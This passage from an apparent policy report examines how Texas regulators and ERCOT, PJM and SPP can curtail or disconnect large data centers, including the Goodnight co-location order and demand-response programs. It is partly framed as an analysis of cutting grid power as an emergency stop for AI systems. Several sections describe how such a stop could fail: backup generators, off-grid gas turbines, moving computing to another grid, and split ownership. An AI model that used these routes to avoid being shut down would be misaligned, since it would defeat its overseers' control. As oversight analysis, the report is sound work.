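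Keeping a data center disconnected depends more on the customer's compliance than disconnecting it does. The customer's control building contains switches for the same high-voltage breakers, so on-site staff may be physically able to close the breakers again. Doing so would break CenterPoint's rules, and the control room would see the change and could reopen the breakers. These safeguards are probably enough in an ordinary power shortage, because the customer has a business to protect and needs the utility's goodwill. It is less clear how well the command link would hold up against someone determined to defeat it.

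### Drills

After the 2021 storm, Texas passed Senate Bill 3, which requires the PUCT and ERCOT to hold simulated or tabletop load shed exercises with power generators and utilities. Each year they must hold at least one in a summer month and one in a winter month. The law does not list large customers among the participants.

Such exercises test whether ERCOT's instructions reach the right people and whether those people know what to do, but they don't require anyone to open a data center's breaker. CenterPoint requires equipment tests when a customer builds its substation, including functional tests in which the breakers trip and close. A breaker could therefore pass its tests before the site opens and then go years without anyone using it to disconnect a running data center.

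A live disconnection test would be expensive because the customer would have to move its work elsewhere or trust its backup power. Without one, though, neither the utility nor the customer can be sure how the whole site would respond. Adding data centers to the tabletop exercises would cost little and would at least establish whom the utility should call.

### Cutting part of a site

Section 9.2.5 requires only that the utility be able to cut off the whole load, not that it be able to reduce a 300 MW site to 200 MW from the control room. The utility normally has to ask the customer to make a partial cut.

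The steel mills described the same limitation in an earlier dispute over a proposal to control how fast large loads change their consumption. According to ERCOT Steel Mills' *NPRR Comments* (2023), most facilities can reduce their load quickly only by opening feeder breakers, which may be inside the plant. A data center can control its computers more finely than a mill can control a furnace, but the utility has no more control over the data center's feeder breakers than over the mill's.

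In CenterPoint's layout, transformers may not share a breaker position, so in a ring bus the utility could in principle open the breakers on either side of one transformer and leave the others connected. It could do this remotely only if it has remote control of the breakers between transformers as well as those next to the lines. The result is also hard to predict, because many data centers have spare transformer capacity and can shift load from one supply to another. Such a site might go on drawing nearly as much power as before.

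The largest campuses are easier to disconnect in part. ERCOT requires newer connections to be arranged so that no single failure would drop more than 1,000 MW, so a site above that size will generally need more than one connection, each with its own breakers. To disconnect the whole campus, the utility would have to open the breakers at every connection, and missing one could leave hundreds of megawatts flowing.

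## The first order: an AI data center beside a Texas wind farm

In July 2026 the PUCT used section 39.169 to set emergency requirements for a data center that shares its grid connection with a power plant. The data center is on the Goodnight campus in the Texas Panhandle, where the developer Crusoe is building AI data centers in partnership with Google. The PUCT allowed the 260 MW data center to share a connection with an existing 265.5 MW wind farm. In return, the data center must be able to stop drawing power from the grid within 30 minutes of an ERCOT instruction, without being paid for doing so. White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* dates the order, in Docket 59220, to July 24, while Utility Dive gives July 23.

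### Two data centers and one wind farm

The wind farm started up in April 2024, according to GridInfo's *Goodnight*. Its owner is FGE Goodnight I, LLC, known in the case as Goodnight Wind. Crusoe planned two data centers, Load One (265 MW) and Load Two (260 MW), behind the farm's connection to the grid.

Both rely on net metering. A meter at the shared connection records the difference between what the farm produces and what the data centers use. If the farm produces 200 MW while the data centers use 260 MW, the site takes 60 MW from the grid.

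Crusoe and Goodnight Wind applied for approval of Load One in late October 2025, according to Latitude Media's *How a Crusoe Google campus became Texas co location test case*, and the PUCT approved the arrangement on April 23, 2026, in Docket 58881. *Texas regulators let data center tap existing wind farm* (Webb, 2026) reported that the vote was 5–0 and that one regulator called the setup the "first of its kind" for the state's main grid. The July order on Load Two was the second for this wind farm but the first to decide whether the size of the power plant limits how much load ERCOT can have curtailed.

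The companies applied for Load Two on January 9, 2026. In March, Crusoe transferred the co-located data centers to Ensign Infrastructure, which replaced Crusoe as the customer. Ensign appears to be a special purpose vehicle, a company set up to hold one project and keep its liabilities separate from the rest of the business.

### How section 39.169 works

If a data center shares an existing power plant's connection and uses its output, everyone else on the grid loses supply they already relied on, and nobody has built a replacement. Texas used to allow this sharing as long as the plant and the customer both registered. ERCOT began requiring a transmission study in 2022, and Senate Bill 6 added a requirement for PUCT approval.

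The section covers a new load of 75 MW or more that pairs with a plant ERCOT had registered as a stand-alone generator by September 1, 2025. It exempts plants whose registration already included a large customer when they started up. It also exempts plants in which the customer's parent company held a majority interest on January 1, 2025.

The plant's owner must first notify ERCOT. Once ERCOT has all the information it needs, it has 120 days to study the effects and send the PUCT its recommendations. The PUCT then has 60 days to approve the arrangement, deny it or attach reasonable conditions. If the PUCT misses that deadline, the law treats the arrangement as approved.

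One condition is compulsory. A plant that offered the grid dispatchable capacity (output an operator can call up on request) must still offer at least as much when ERCOT asks for it ahead of an expected emergency. The PUCT can also choose to require the customer to reduce load "during certain events", the plant to make capacity available then, or both. ERCOT (2025) also distinguishes between compulsory and optional conditions in its summary of the law.

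Crusoe argued that the compulsory condition could not apply to Goodnight because wind power is not dispatchable. Crusoe had a good case on the wording of that condition. But the optional conditions refer to "capacity" without the word "dispatchable", and they separately mention reducing the customer's load, so the PUCT did not need the compulsory condition to reach the same result.

### The standard conditions

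The PUCT wrote its general rules for these arrangements in Project 58479. While its staff were drafting them, Crusoe asked for a definition of "new large load customer" and for clarity about projects already far along in ERCOT's queue, to spare them delays that they could not have planned for. The PUCT adopted strict rules over developers' objections. White & Case lists four standard conditions:

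- **Curtailment:** the data center must be able to cut its full load within 30 minutes of an ERCOT emergency instruction, and nobody pays it for doing so.
- **No paid programs:** it may not join any program that pays customers to reduce their use.
- **No substitutes:** in an emergency the paired plant's own capacity must go to the grid. The data center can't keep running and offer power from somewhere else, such as a group of batteries in other places.
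- **Idle lines:** if the arrangement causes a transmission asset to carry at least 25% less power than expected, the parties may have to cover the cost so that other customers do not.

The 30-minute limit is best treated as a term of the Goodnight orders. Section 39.169 doesn't specify a number of minutes, and the PUCT decides on conditions for each arrangement separately, after ERCOT makes a recommendation for that site, so a later order could set a different limit.

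### Why ERCOT wanted 525.5 MW

The April order had already required 265.5 MW of curtailment from Load One, a figure equal to the wind farm's full rating. ERCOT recommended that Load Two curtail all of its 260 MW as well, which brought the total to 525.5 MW behind a 265.5 MW generator. (Load One's own demand is half a megawatt lower, so the two data centers together use 525 MW.)

Ensign, Crusoe and Goodnight Wind called this double counting. In their view, section 39.169 exists only to make up for what the grid loses when a generator starts serving a private customer. A 265.5 MW wind farm can't take more than 265.5 MW from the grid, and Load One's curtailment already gives that back. They also complained that ERCOT had made its recommendation without considering whether Load One would already be off, or what the wind farm would be producing at the time.

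The figures below show the flow through the shared connection, assuming that the data center runs at full power unless it is off and that no other generation contributes. The middle row uses the farm's average output of about 91 MW, or 34% of its rating, calculated from GridInfo's figure of 796.9 gigawatt-hours for annual generation.

| Wind farm's output | Both data centers running | Only Load Two running | Both off |
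|---|---|---|---|
| 265.5 MW (full) | Site draws 259.5 MW | Site supplies 5.5 MW | Site supplies 265.5 MW |
| 91 MW (average) | Site draws 434 MW | Site draws 169 MW | Site supplies 91 MW |
| 0 MW (calm) | Site draws 525 MW | Site draws 260 MW | No flow |

At full wind, switching off Load One improves the grid's position by 265 MW, almost exactly the farm's output, as the companies argued. The PUCT looked instead at how much of the farm's power would reach the grid through the shared connection, which would be only 5.5 MW with Load Two still running. It held that the curtailment conditions are meant to make the plant's capacity fully available to the grid in an emergency, and Load Two would prevent that by using the power first.

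The PUCT's point about absorbed power does not show that Load Two harms the grid more than an ordinary customer of the same size would. If Load Two had its own connection a mile away and the wind farm sent all its power to the grid, the balance between supply and demand would be the same as with Load Two behind the farm's meter, as long as the lines could carry the power.

ERCOT's argument about incentives is stronger. ERCOT warned that if the generator's size capped the obligation to curtail, developers could pair large computing sites with nominal generators. A developer could put a 1,000 MW data center beside a 50 MW generator and have to curtail only 50 MW. The other 950 MW would stay on until ERCOT reached firm load shed, and even then the utility could choose not to cut it. The PUCT also regarded the conditions as something developers choose to accept in exchange for a faster connection.

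The lower rows of the table support a different complaint. On a calm day the farm has no power to send to the grid, yet both data centers must still cut their demand to zero, which relieves the grid of 525 MW. Ensign called the rules "a massive, free ancillary service", meaning that ERCOT would get free help of a kind it normally buys. That describes the effect fairly, but the same effect gives a grid operator a reason to want the rule.

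The PUCT sided with ERCOT and its own staff. White & Case concludes that emergency curtailment at such sites can exceed the paired generator's capacity.

### Damaged hardware and lost work

Crusoe also said, in filings that Latitude Media quotes, that an AI data center could not safely stop in 30 minutes and needed at least an hour. With less time, Crusoe said, its servers could suffer "cascading hardware failures", and unfinished computing work would be lost for good.

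The PUCT replied that ERCOT's operational needs "override any individualized concerns" about the hardware, and that a developer who wants to connect quickly by sharing a generator's connection accepts the risk. It did not have to decide whether a fast stop would damage the hardware, so the order provides little evidence of how much damage one would do.

Some loss is plausible, since servers still need cooling while they shut down. But large AI training runs normally save their progress at intervals, so a run stopped with half an hour's warning should lose at most the work done since its last save. A site with enough backup generation would not have to stop computing. Crusoe also had a commercial reason to ask for more time.

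The dispute suggests how an owner might respond to an AI emergency stop. In this case, the owner argued against a 30-minute limit for a planned, lawful curtailment with a known purpose. An owner suddenly ordered to stop a profitable AI system would probably raise the same objections more forcefully, and the exception for equipment damage in ERCOT's rules would give the companies carrying out the order a reason to consider them.

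### The final terms

The companies did win one change. ERCOT must give at least 60 minutes' notice "when practicable". That gives Crusoe the hour it wanted, but only when ERCOT can foresee the emergency. The data center may also volunteer to respond within 10 minutes.

If the data center does not curtail, the order allows for "physical breaker disconnection if necessary", according to Utility Dive's summary. ERCOT's Planning Guide requires a separate breaker at shared sites, which is useful here because it cuts off the data center and leaves the wind farm connected.

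ERCOT can probably use the order earlier in a shortage than it could use section 39.170(a), which applies only during firm load shed. White & Case describes the trigger as an ERCOT instruction during a transmission emergency, and says the PUCT had in mind anticipated emergencies as well as actual ones. The order still depends on a grid problem, so ERCOT could not invoke it in response to what the computers were doing.

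The site changed hands during the case, but the conditions attach to the physical assets and bind later owners, so a change of ownership does not remove them. Between July 2029 and July 2031, 36 to 60 months after the order, Goodnight Wind and Ensign must jointly ask the PUCT to decide whether to extend, change or end the conditions. The law requires a review at least every five years unless the conditions have a fixed term.

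The order also removes the curtailable data centers from the load shed obligations of two electric cooperatives, Golden Spread and Greenbelt, so that the cooperatives' other customers do not have to make up for load that is already off.

The PUCT kept the ban on paid programs over Ensign's objection. Ensign had called data centers "among the highest-quality demand response resources available in ERCOT" and said the ban favored power plants over customers who could provide the same relief. The idle-lines condition had no effect because ERCOT found no transmission assets that the arrangement would strand or leave underused.

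### What the order leaves untouched

The order limits how much power the data center takes from the grid but lets its owner decide how to comply. According to Latitude Media, the data center can slow its computing or switch to backup power. With enough generators, Load Two could fully obey an ERCOT instruction, let its breaker open, and keep every server running.

The order may even encourage owners to build that capability. Chris Talley, co-founder of GridTracker, wrote on LinkedIn after the decision that sharing a connection in this way "now essentially requires full backup capacity". He later told Utility Dive that he meant enough to run the load off the grid for a meaningful time, but he called this an "untested assumption". If emergencies are rare, an owner might prefer to pause its computers for a few hours a year. But White & Case also suggests that the 30-minute rule could push developers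 toward long-duration batteries and sites that can run entirely on their own. That would make it harder to stop an AI system by cutting its grid supply.

Crusoe's plans for the wider Goodnight campus include 933 MW of gas turbines that will not connect to the grid, 1.8 times the combined demand of Load One and Load Two. Computers that run on those turbines would draw no grid power for ERCOT to curtail, so an instruction under the order would not affect them. The same might become true of Load Two if Crusoe or Ensign ever ran cables to it from the turbines.

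The corporate structure divides the campus in a similar way. Ensign holds the part that shares the wind farm's connection, but not the gas-fired expansion. Google confirmed that it has an agreement for the wind energy but told Wired it had no "contract in place" for the gas turbines. An authority that wanted to halt all the computing at Goodnight would have to deal with more than one company and more than one source of power, and the order would help it halt only part of the site.

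Other developers will soon learn how far the PUCT's reasoning extends. CyrusOne wants to build a 760 MW data center campus at a Calpine gas plant in Freestone County, and Amazon and Vistra have applied to build one beside the Comanche Peak nuclear plant. A gas plant's output is dispatchable, so the compulsory condition should apply to it directly. In the Goodnight case, Texas Competitive Power Advocates and the gas producer BKV argued that the PUCT's approach could discourage such projects. The PUCT's staff replied that the law did not allow either organization to take part in the case, and the order did not address their arguments.

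Some developers may try to avoid the conditions by using a newer ERCOT option, the Withdrawal-Limited Private Use Network, in which a site with its own generation accepts a firm cap on its net draw from the grid. ERCOT would have less grid power to curtail at such a site, and more of the site's computing would run on generators that ERCOT's instructions to reduce grid demand do not switch off.

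## Paid and contractual power cuts for data centers

Many large electricity customers agree in advance to use less power when the grid is short of it, in return for a payment, a lower bill or an earlier connection. This arrangement, called demand response, can save everyone money because paying a factory to stop for a few hours a year often costs less than building a power plant to run only in those hours.

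A data center gains from such a deal only if the reward exceeds what it loses by stopping. *The Texas Flex* (Rhodes and Weber, 2026) reports that wholesale power in Texas often costs tens of dollars per megawatt-hour (MWh) and that ERCOT's market caps the price at $5,000. It also cites estimates that the capacity of some gigawatt-scale data centers is worth billions of dollars a year. A 1 GW site that runs all year uses 8.76 million MWh, so a value of $5 billion a year would come to about $570 per MWh. At that value, the owner should keep running at a power price of $200 per MWh and stop at $5,000. A sudden stop probably costs more than $570 per MWh, because that average leaves out broken contracts and annoyed customers.

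Such an owner would gain far more from connecting early than from any likely payment for cutting back, since each extra year of operation would bring in the full $5 billion. A May presentation from the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG, 2026) also lists faster connection as a stronger incentive than price.

Texas has several arrangements of this kind, at different stages of development:

| Arrangement | Trigger | Time to respond | Who makes the cut | Reward |
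|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Response Service | Reserves below 3,000 MW and not expected to recover within 30 minutes | 10 or 30 minutes | The customer | Contract payment |
| Reserves sold by large customers | Falling frequency, or an ERCOT instruction | Automatic by relay; otherwise 10 or 30 minutes | A relay on site, or the customer | Market payment |
| Section 39.170(b) service | An anticipated emergency | At least 24 hours | The customer | Payment set by bidding |
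| Controllable load | ERCOT's regular dispatch | Every five minutes | The customer's control system | Buys power only at prices it accepts; can sell reserves |
| Provisional controllable load | ERCOT's regular dispatch | 5–10 minutes for the full flexible range, in a May 2026 draft | The customer's control system | Earlier connection |
| Voluntary early curtailment | Reserves below 3,100 MW | 30 minutes | The customer, or the utility if the customer fails | Its utility has less load to shed |

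### Emergency and reserve services

A data center can sell Emergency Response Service by running a backup generator, without shutting down any servers. The Texas Administrative Code lets dispatchable generators supply the service if they are not registered with ERCOT as ordinary power plants, and a backup generator can qualify. ERCOT buys the service for blocks of hours within a contract term, so a customer does not have to be available around the clock.

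ERCOT also buys reserves in daily and real-time markets from power plants that hold back some output and customers that stand ready to cut their load. These customers include the industrial ones that ERCOT pays to cut back at alert level 2. *Voluntary Registration of Loads with Curtailable Load Capabilities* (2025), an ERCOT rule change, assumes that customers supplying reserves reduce their load over 10 minutes for the faster reserves and 30 minutes for the slowest.

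Some customers who sell this service have "high-set" under-frequency relays, which open a breaker at a higher frequency than the utilities' own relays do. Nobody on site has to cooperate when the relay cuts the power. But the customer chose to sell the service, and these relays, like the utilities' own, respond only to frequency.

### What bitcoin miners do when prices rise

Some of the largest cuts in power use by computing sites in Texas happen without any instruction from ERCOT. A bitcoin miner's computers make many independent guesses to try to earn new coins, so stopping them costs little beyond the income from the time they are off. If mining brings in $100 per MWh and power costs $500, the miner loses $400 on every MWh it uses and does better to switch off.

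In *ERCOT Experience With Flexibility in Large Loads* (Springer, 2023), ERCOT's manager for large-load customers said that many could curtail in less than five minutes, and that their load could change by hundreds of megawatts in seconds to a few minutes. Most did so outside ERCOT's dispatch and without telling ERCOT. ERCOT did not know the price at which each site would curtail, or whether a private power contract would affect the site's decision.

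ERCOT then checked how reliably large flexible customers responded to high prices. *Integrating Large, Flexible Loads* (Springer, 2023) covers 18 of them between October 2022 and August 2023, and reports how often each curtailed during five-minute intervals with high prices. The average, weighted by size, was 66%. Individual customers ranged from 37% to 97%, and larger sites curtailed less often on average.

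The weighted average was 79% in the summer months that determine transmission charges and 48% in the rest of the year. Texas bases a large customer's transmission charges for the following year on its use during the busiest 15 minutes of each month from June to September, one hour in total. According to Rhodes and Weber, a customer that predicts those intervals and switches off can reduce its costs, sometimes by more than 30%. Springer concluded that many of the 18 were mainly avoiding these charges rather than responding to high prices, though some may have become better at responding by the summer.

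Electricity demand in Texas no longer peaks when supply is tightest. Demand tends to peak between 4 and 5 p.m., but solar power now covers much of it. Supply is generally tightest between 7 and 9 p.m., after sunset and before the wind picks up. A cryptocurrency miner could switch off at 4:30 to save on transmission charges and be running again at 8:00, when the grid has the least power to spare.

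Senate Bill 6 told the PUCT to review the charges and amend its rules by the end of 2026. Draft recommendations from the PUCT's staff include using 12 monthly peaks instead of four, measuring each over 30 minutes, and perhaps setting a minimum charge for large customers. A minimum charge would spread costs more fairly, but it would also weaken one of the main reasons these sites have had for cutting their power use.

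ERCOT's data also show that high prices did not always keep large customers offline. On 27 days in 2023, at least 350 MW of large load stayed on while prices exceeded $500 per MWh. That was about 14% of the 2,528 MW that ERCOT believed was operating. On eight days that summer, at least 300 MW came back on within 15 minutes while prices were above $250 per MWh and reserves were falling.

If ERCOT expects customers to curtail and they don't, the grid may slide into an emergency. But it can't always plan for them to stay on, because when they do curtail, it will have paid power plants to run unnecessarily. Even prompt curtailment can cause trouble, because when many sites cut their use together, the price falls and they all have a reason to start up again. In 155 five-minute intervals during the first eight months of 2023, large loads changed their use by more than the entire reserve ERCOT had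 bought to smooth out such changes.

AI data centers will probably be less responsive than cryptocurrency miners, since their computing tends to earn more per MWh. The available figures don't separate the two. *ERCOT Large Load Loss/Reduction Events 2020-2024* (Gravois, 2025) counted 6,779 MW of large load approved to connect in May 2025, more than 90% of it data centers or cryptocurrency mines. The sites' individual peaks added up to 4,616 MW, but the most they had ever drawn at once was 3,352 MW. Some of that gap probably comes from sites switching off when others were running, and some from sites that were still growing.

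In Texas, the PUCT now requires cryptocurrency miners above 75 MW to register if they can interrupt at least 10% of their load. Power Magazine quotes Gleeson, the PUCT's chairman, as saying regulators and ERCOT "need to know the location and power needs" of these sites.

### The new service with a day's notice

The paid service in section 39.170(b) of Texas's 2025 law covers shortages that ERCOT can predict at least a day ahead, such as those caused by a forecast winter storm. Participants must stay curtailed until the energy emergency alert ends or ERCOT can safely let them return. The load shed of February 2021 lasted nearly three days, so a participant could lose several days of business in a single event.

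The law bars any customer that curtails in response to wholesale prices or takes part in another reliability service from this paid service. This is sensible, because the grid gains nothing by paying a cryptocurrency miner to switch off when high prices would have made it do so anyway. The service therefore best suits data centers that normally keep running when prices are high.

ERCOT has to decide which customers count as responding to prices, and its own study suggests that this will be difficult. All 18 customers in the study were off during some of the high-price intervals, but many of them may have been avoiding transmission charges. A strict definition could exclude nearly every flexible site in Texas, while a loose one would mean paying some of them for cuts they already make.

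Backup generators raise a similar problem. Late in a shortage, some sites may have to run their generators or cut their power use without pay, and the law expressly allows these sites to join the paid service as well. If the final rules let participants switch to backup generation, a data center could be paid a day ahead for help that ERCOT might otherwise have obtained for free.

The act sets neither a price for the paid service nor a penalty for failing to perform. Part of the PUCT's proposed Rule 25.521 covers the service. Because the service involves a day's notice, it would be a poor model for an AI emergency stop even without the requirement that a grid emergency be expected.

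### Letting ERCOT set the load

ERCOT prefers to manage customers whose power use is unpredictable by including them in its dispatch. About every five minutes, its market software finds the cheapest way to meet demand without overloading any transmission line, and sends each power plant a target for its output. It also sends each controllable load a target for how much power to use.

The customer submits bids for the power it wants. A data center might bid up to $300 per MWh for its first 100 MW and up to $80 for the next 50. If the price rises to $150, the software lowers the data center's target by 50 MW. ERCOT sends the target to the company that represents the customer in the market, and the site's control system carries it out.

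Miners and data centers can still choose their price, and they can earn extra by selling reserves. ERCOT has already accounted for the reduction when it instructs the power plants, which keeps sites from repeatedly dropping off and returning together. In 2023, most large loads still preferred to stay outside the system.

### Batch Zero

In 2026 ERCOT found a stronger incentive than reserve payments. It used to study each large connection request separately, but with hundreds of requests in the queue, every new project could invalidate the studies of the others. Under a transitional process called Batch Zero, it studies many requests together and allocates each one the megawatts that the transmission network can reliably serve in each year. Developers must then commit money or leave the batch. The PUCT approved the process on June 18, 2026, when the queue stood at 438 GW (Walton, 2026, *Texas,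 facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*). In September, during the governor's audit, ERCOT released estimates for the data center projects in the batch (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*).

Suppose a developer wants 500 MW but the lines can support only 200 MW until new ones are built. An ordinary customer would have to wait for the other 300 MW, but a provisional controllable load could use it whenever the network has spare capacity, as long as it reduces its load when ERCOT's software lowers the site's target.

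ERCOT's *Related to PGRR145, Batch Zero Process for Large Load Interconnections* (2026), a draft from May 1, sets out the terms. The developer signs a notarized form acknowledging that ERCOT does not guarantee it can ever serve the full amount. The site must be able to cut 10% to 20% of its flexible load each minute, unless ERCOT orders a different speed for reliability. For the 300 MW in this example, that means 30 to 60 MW a minute, so cutting all of it would take five to ten minutes. The site may not sell reserves.

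The draft also addresses a problem specific to rich customers. ERCOT's software has a maximum price for each transmission limit, which is the most it will spend to relieve an overloaded line. If a data center bids high enough for its power, the software will let the line exceed its limit rather than cut the data center. The draft therefore caps the bid when a line is close to that point.

In a hypothetical example, a line has a maximum price of $4,000 per MW of relief, and cutting a data center's load by 10 MW relieves the line by 1 MW. The relief from each megawatt cut is therefore worth up to $400. If power costs $50 elsewhere on the grid, the software caps the data center's bid at $449.99, one cent below the point at which it would overload the line instead of cutting the data center. The data center is cut even if it would have paid $5,000 to keep running. The cap applies only if the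 relief to the line is at least 2% of the reduction in the site's load.

ERCOT would check each month whether a provisional load had met the limits on speed in at least 90% of the minutes that count. A site that repeatedly failed, or ignored dispatch instructions, could lose its provisional status, on top of any other penalties. It would then have to stay within its firm allocation, 200 MW in this example, until ERCOT had done new studies. That is a serious threat to a company that values an early connection at billions of dollars. An owner could also leave voluntarily with 120 days' notice and would face the same limit.

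Dispatch is probably ERCOT's quickest routine way to lower a particular data center's load, since it doesn't require a phone call or opening a breaker. Its use as an emergency stop is limited because ERCOT's software can reduce only the flexible part of the load, so in this example up to 200 MW of computing could continue. Dispatch also depends on the data center's own equipment following the target.

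In July 2026 ERCOT was considering another fast route. It would be for developers who bring their own generators and accept a cap on the power their site draws from the grid, much as in a Withdrawal-Limited Private Use Network. Rhodes and Weber explain that if a generator failed, the site would have to reduce its load rather than draw more from the grid.

### Volunteers who cut back early

Under the voluntary early-curtailment category, a utility adjusts its load shed obligations to reflect a large customer that is already off. In spring 2025, ERCOT repeatedly asked its committees to wait because Senate Bill 6 also dealt with cutting large users before an energy emergency and might conflict with the proposed category. By June 11 ERCOT saw no likely conflict, and the next day its main technical committee unanimously recommended the change. ERCOT expected the software work to take 10 to 14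 months and cost between $700,000 and $1 million.

A group of industrial customers insisted on adding the word "voluntary" to the name. ERCOT agreed that joining would be voluntary but noted that customers who joined would be required to perform. The utility Oncor also won an amendment that makes it harder to quit by requiring the transmission operator's written consent as well.

While these customers are off, ERCOT's pricing software adds their load back into its price calculation, with bids rising from $300 per MWh for the first megawatt to $700 for the last. Otherwise, their cuts would lower the market price during a shortage and discourage power plants from producing more. Senate Bill 6 also requires a price adjustment for the new paid service.

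Unusually, customers in this category can be disconnected if they refuse to cut their power use. Most of the other arrangements rely on the customer wanting to keep its payments or its place on the grid. That is usually enough in a power shortage, when the grid can tolerate a few customers defaulting. But a company that values its computing above the penalty can keep running and pay, and an AI emergency stop would have to work on such a company.

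### Slowing or moving the computing

An AI data center can also reduce its power use without switching machines off. Emerald AI (2025), which sells software for this purpose, told Pennsylvania's utility regulator in a filing that the software can slow computing down or move it to another data center. The company argued that this flexibility could help large sites connect to the grid sooner.

Its case and Crusoe's claim that an AI data center needs at least an hour to stop safely could both be right, because slowing a job is much less disruptive than stopping it. Each company had a commercial reason for its view.

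Slowing an AI system or moving it to another data center works for the grid operator if the original site's power use falls in time, but neither shuts the system down. A slowed system takes longer to finish its work, while a relocated one may run at full speed on another grid, where ERCOT has no authority.

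## Disconnection rules outside Texas

PJM Interconnection and the Southwest Power Pool (SPP) both asked federal regulators in 2026 for permission to cut power to some new data centers before other customers. PJM's grid serves 67 million people and includes the data centers of Northern Virginia, while SPP's covers the middle of the country. Regulators gave SPP permission for sites that accept the risk in exchange for an early connection, but did not grant most of PJM's request.

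Both operators answer to FERC, which regulates wholesale power sales and interstate transmission. The states regulate retail sales, including most of the power that utilities sell to data centers. Texas largely avoids this division because ERCOT's grid lies within the state and has few links to its neighbors. FERC therefore does not regulate ERCOT's market, and Texas lawmakers could write one law for ERCOT, the utilities and their customers. PJM's grid spans 13 states and the District of Columbia, and each has its own retail regulator.

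### PJM's plan to cut new data centers first

PJM runs auctions in which power plants commit to be available in a future year. The last two fell short of PJM's reliability target, by 6,623 MW for 2027–28 and 6,831 MW for 2028–29, according to Power Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen*. PJM expects peak demand to rise by about 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, about 30 GW of it from data centers. Missing the target makes blackouts more likely but not certain, because the target includes a margin for rare extremes.

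In January 2026 PJM's board told its staff to develop a way to curtail new demand that does not bring its own new generation, according to the utility company Exelon's *Develop Process to Provide Large Load Customers Flexibility to Connect* (2026). PJM (2026) argued to FERC in July that such customers "should not negatively impact reliability for other load". It filed the plan on August 13 under the name Interim Resource Adequacy Service.

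The plan applied to sites with a peak demand of at least 50 MW that entered service after June 1, 2027. A site could reduce or eliminate its exposure to cuts by paying for new power plants or other new capacity. If a 300 MW data center had secured 200 MW of qualifying capacity, only the remaining 100 MW of its demand would have been subject to cuts. The capacity could come from several plants and generally had to stay in PJM's auctions for ten years.

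In a shortage, PJM would first have called on available power plants and on customers who cut back in response to prices, and reduced some of its trade with neighboring grids. It would then have turned to the new data centers, before customers who sell emergency demand response. PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026) places this step at alert level 1 and involuntary cuts to everyone else, which PJM calls a "manual load dump", at level 3. The plan would therefore have applied to data centers much earlier in an emergency than section 39.170(a) of the Texas law does.

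PJM would have warned utilities to prepare, then instructed them to reduce demand. Its summary doesn't specify a number of minutes for either step. According to the American Public Power Association, PJM would have divided the total reduction among areas in proportion to their uncovered new load. If PJM needed a reduction of 1,000 MW and one area had three quarters of the uncovered load, that area would have had to cut 750 MW. States and utilities would have determined which sites this affected.

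As under section 39.170(a), the sites could have switched to backup generators and kept their computers running, but under PJM's plan they would also have been paid for it. PJM's *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path* (2026) required utilities to offer compensation, and the August filing capped the rate at half the penalty that PJM charges power plants for failing to perform.

### Why FERC rejected it

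On October 9, FERC rejected most of the plan, including the curtailment service and the rules on bringing new capacity. It said the plan intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). *Strike Two* (2026), in the gas trade publication Marcellus Drilling News, reports that FERC kept two small pieces. The article gives the intrusion on state jurisdiction as the main reason for the rejection.

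PJM had tried to respect the states' role by letting them and the utilities choose which customers to disconnect. But its plan would still have decided the more important question of whether one class of retail customers should lose power before the others. The worry about discrimination is also understandable, because two identical data centers, one opening in May 2027 and the other in July, could have had very different protection in the same emergency. PJM could reply that the later site would add demand to a grid with no spare capacity, but so would the earlier one if it opened during a shortfall.

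The decision leaves the issue largely to the states, according to *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026), a news digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists. A state could require its own utilities to cut off data centers first, much as Texas might. An emergency across PJM's entire grid could then affect data centers in one state but not those in a neighboring state.

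### What PJM can do now

PJM can still order a manual load dump at the end of its emergency sequence, and utilities make the cuts, as in Texas. Utilities can disconnect both old and new data centers under such an order, but it doesn't require them to do so before cutting off homes or shops. They also have the same practical reasons as in Texas to avoid disconnecting big high-voltage customers.

It is also unclear whether PJM can avoid the problem by turning data centers away. Its independent market monitor, which watches the market for abuses, filed a complaint asking FERC to find that PJM may refuse service to large loads it cannot supply reliably. FERC denied the complaint on March 23, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads* (2026).

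FERC has approved narrower curtailment terms in PJM for data centers that share a site with a power plant. In December 2025 it found PJM's rules for such sites unreasonable and told PJM to create new transmission services for them:

- **Interim service** lets a customer connect before it can get firm service. In return, the customer accepts curtailment ahead of an emergency, according to K&L Gates' *FERC Orders PJM to Reform Tariff for Co-Located Generation and Load*.
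- **Contract-demand services**, one firm and one non-firm, limit the site to an agreed draw from the grid. They require a protection scheme that enforces the limit, as JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads* explains.

The protection scheme is the closest thing in PJM's new rules to the breaker that Texas requires, but its purpose is to keep the site from drawing more than its agreed amount of power, for instance after the neighboring power plant fails. It does not act while the site stays within that limit, even if someone urgently wants to stop the computers.

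In June 2026, FERC's *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026) set some of the rates and terms for these services but accepted only part of PJM's filing and asked for further changes, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026).

All of these services apply to customers who choose them. PJM already serves about 10 GW of large computing sites, by the count in PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026), and even the rejected plan would have left them out. (The ride-through rules that PJM proposed in November would cover existing sites.)

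### The Southwest Power Pool's bargain

SPP runs the grid in 17 states, from northern Texas to Montana. Its territory includes part of Texas outside ERCOT's grid, so a data center there would come under SPP's operating rules.

SPP normally requires a utility to have enough generation for the customers it serves. New plants and lines can take years to build, and SPP has loosened its process in stages to let large customers start sooner. In January, FERC accepted SPP's faster way to study large loads together with the generators that will supply them (FERC, 2026). SPP aims to finish these studies within 90 days.

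On June 5 FERC approved the Southwest Power Pool's (SPP) Conditional High Impact Large Load Service, which lets a data center use spare transmission capacity for up to seven years while it waits for firm service. SPP may cut that supply when the transmission system is constrained or in an emergency, Utility Dive reported. The service is open to sites of at least 50 MW that connect above 69 kilovolts, and to sites of at least 10 MW at lower voltages, according to *FERC Approves SPP Non-Firm, Large-Load Transmission Service*, an article by the compliance consultancy Certrec.

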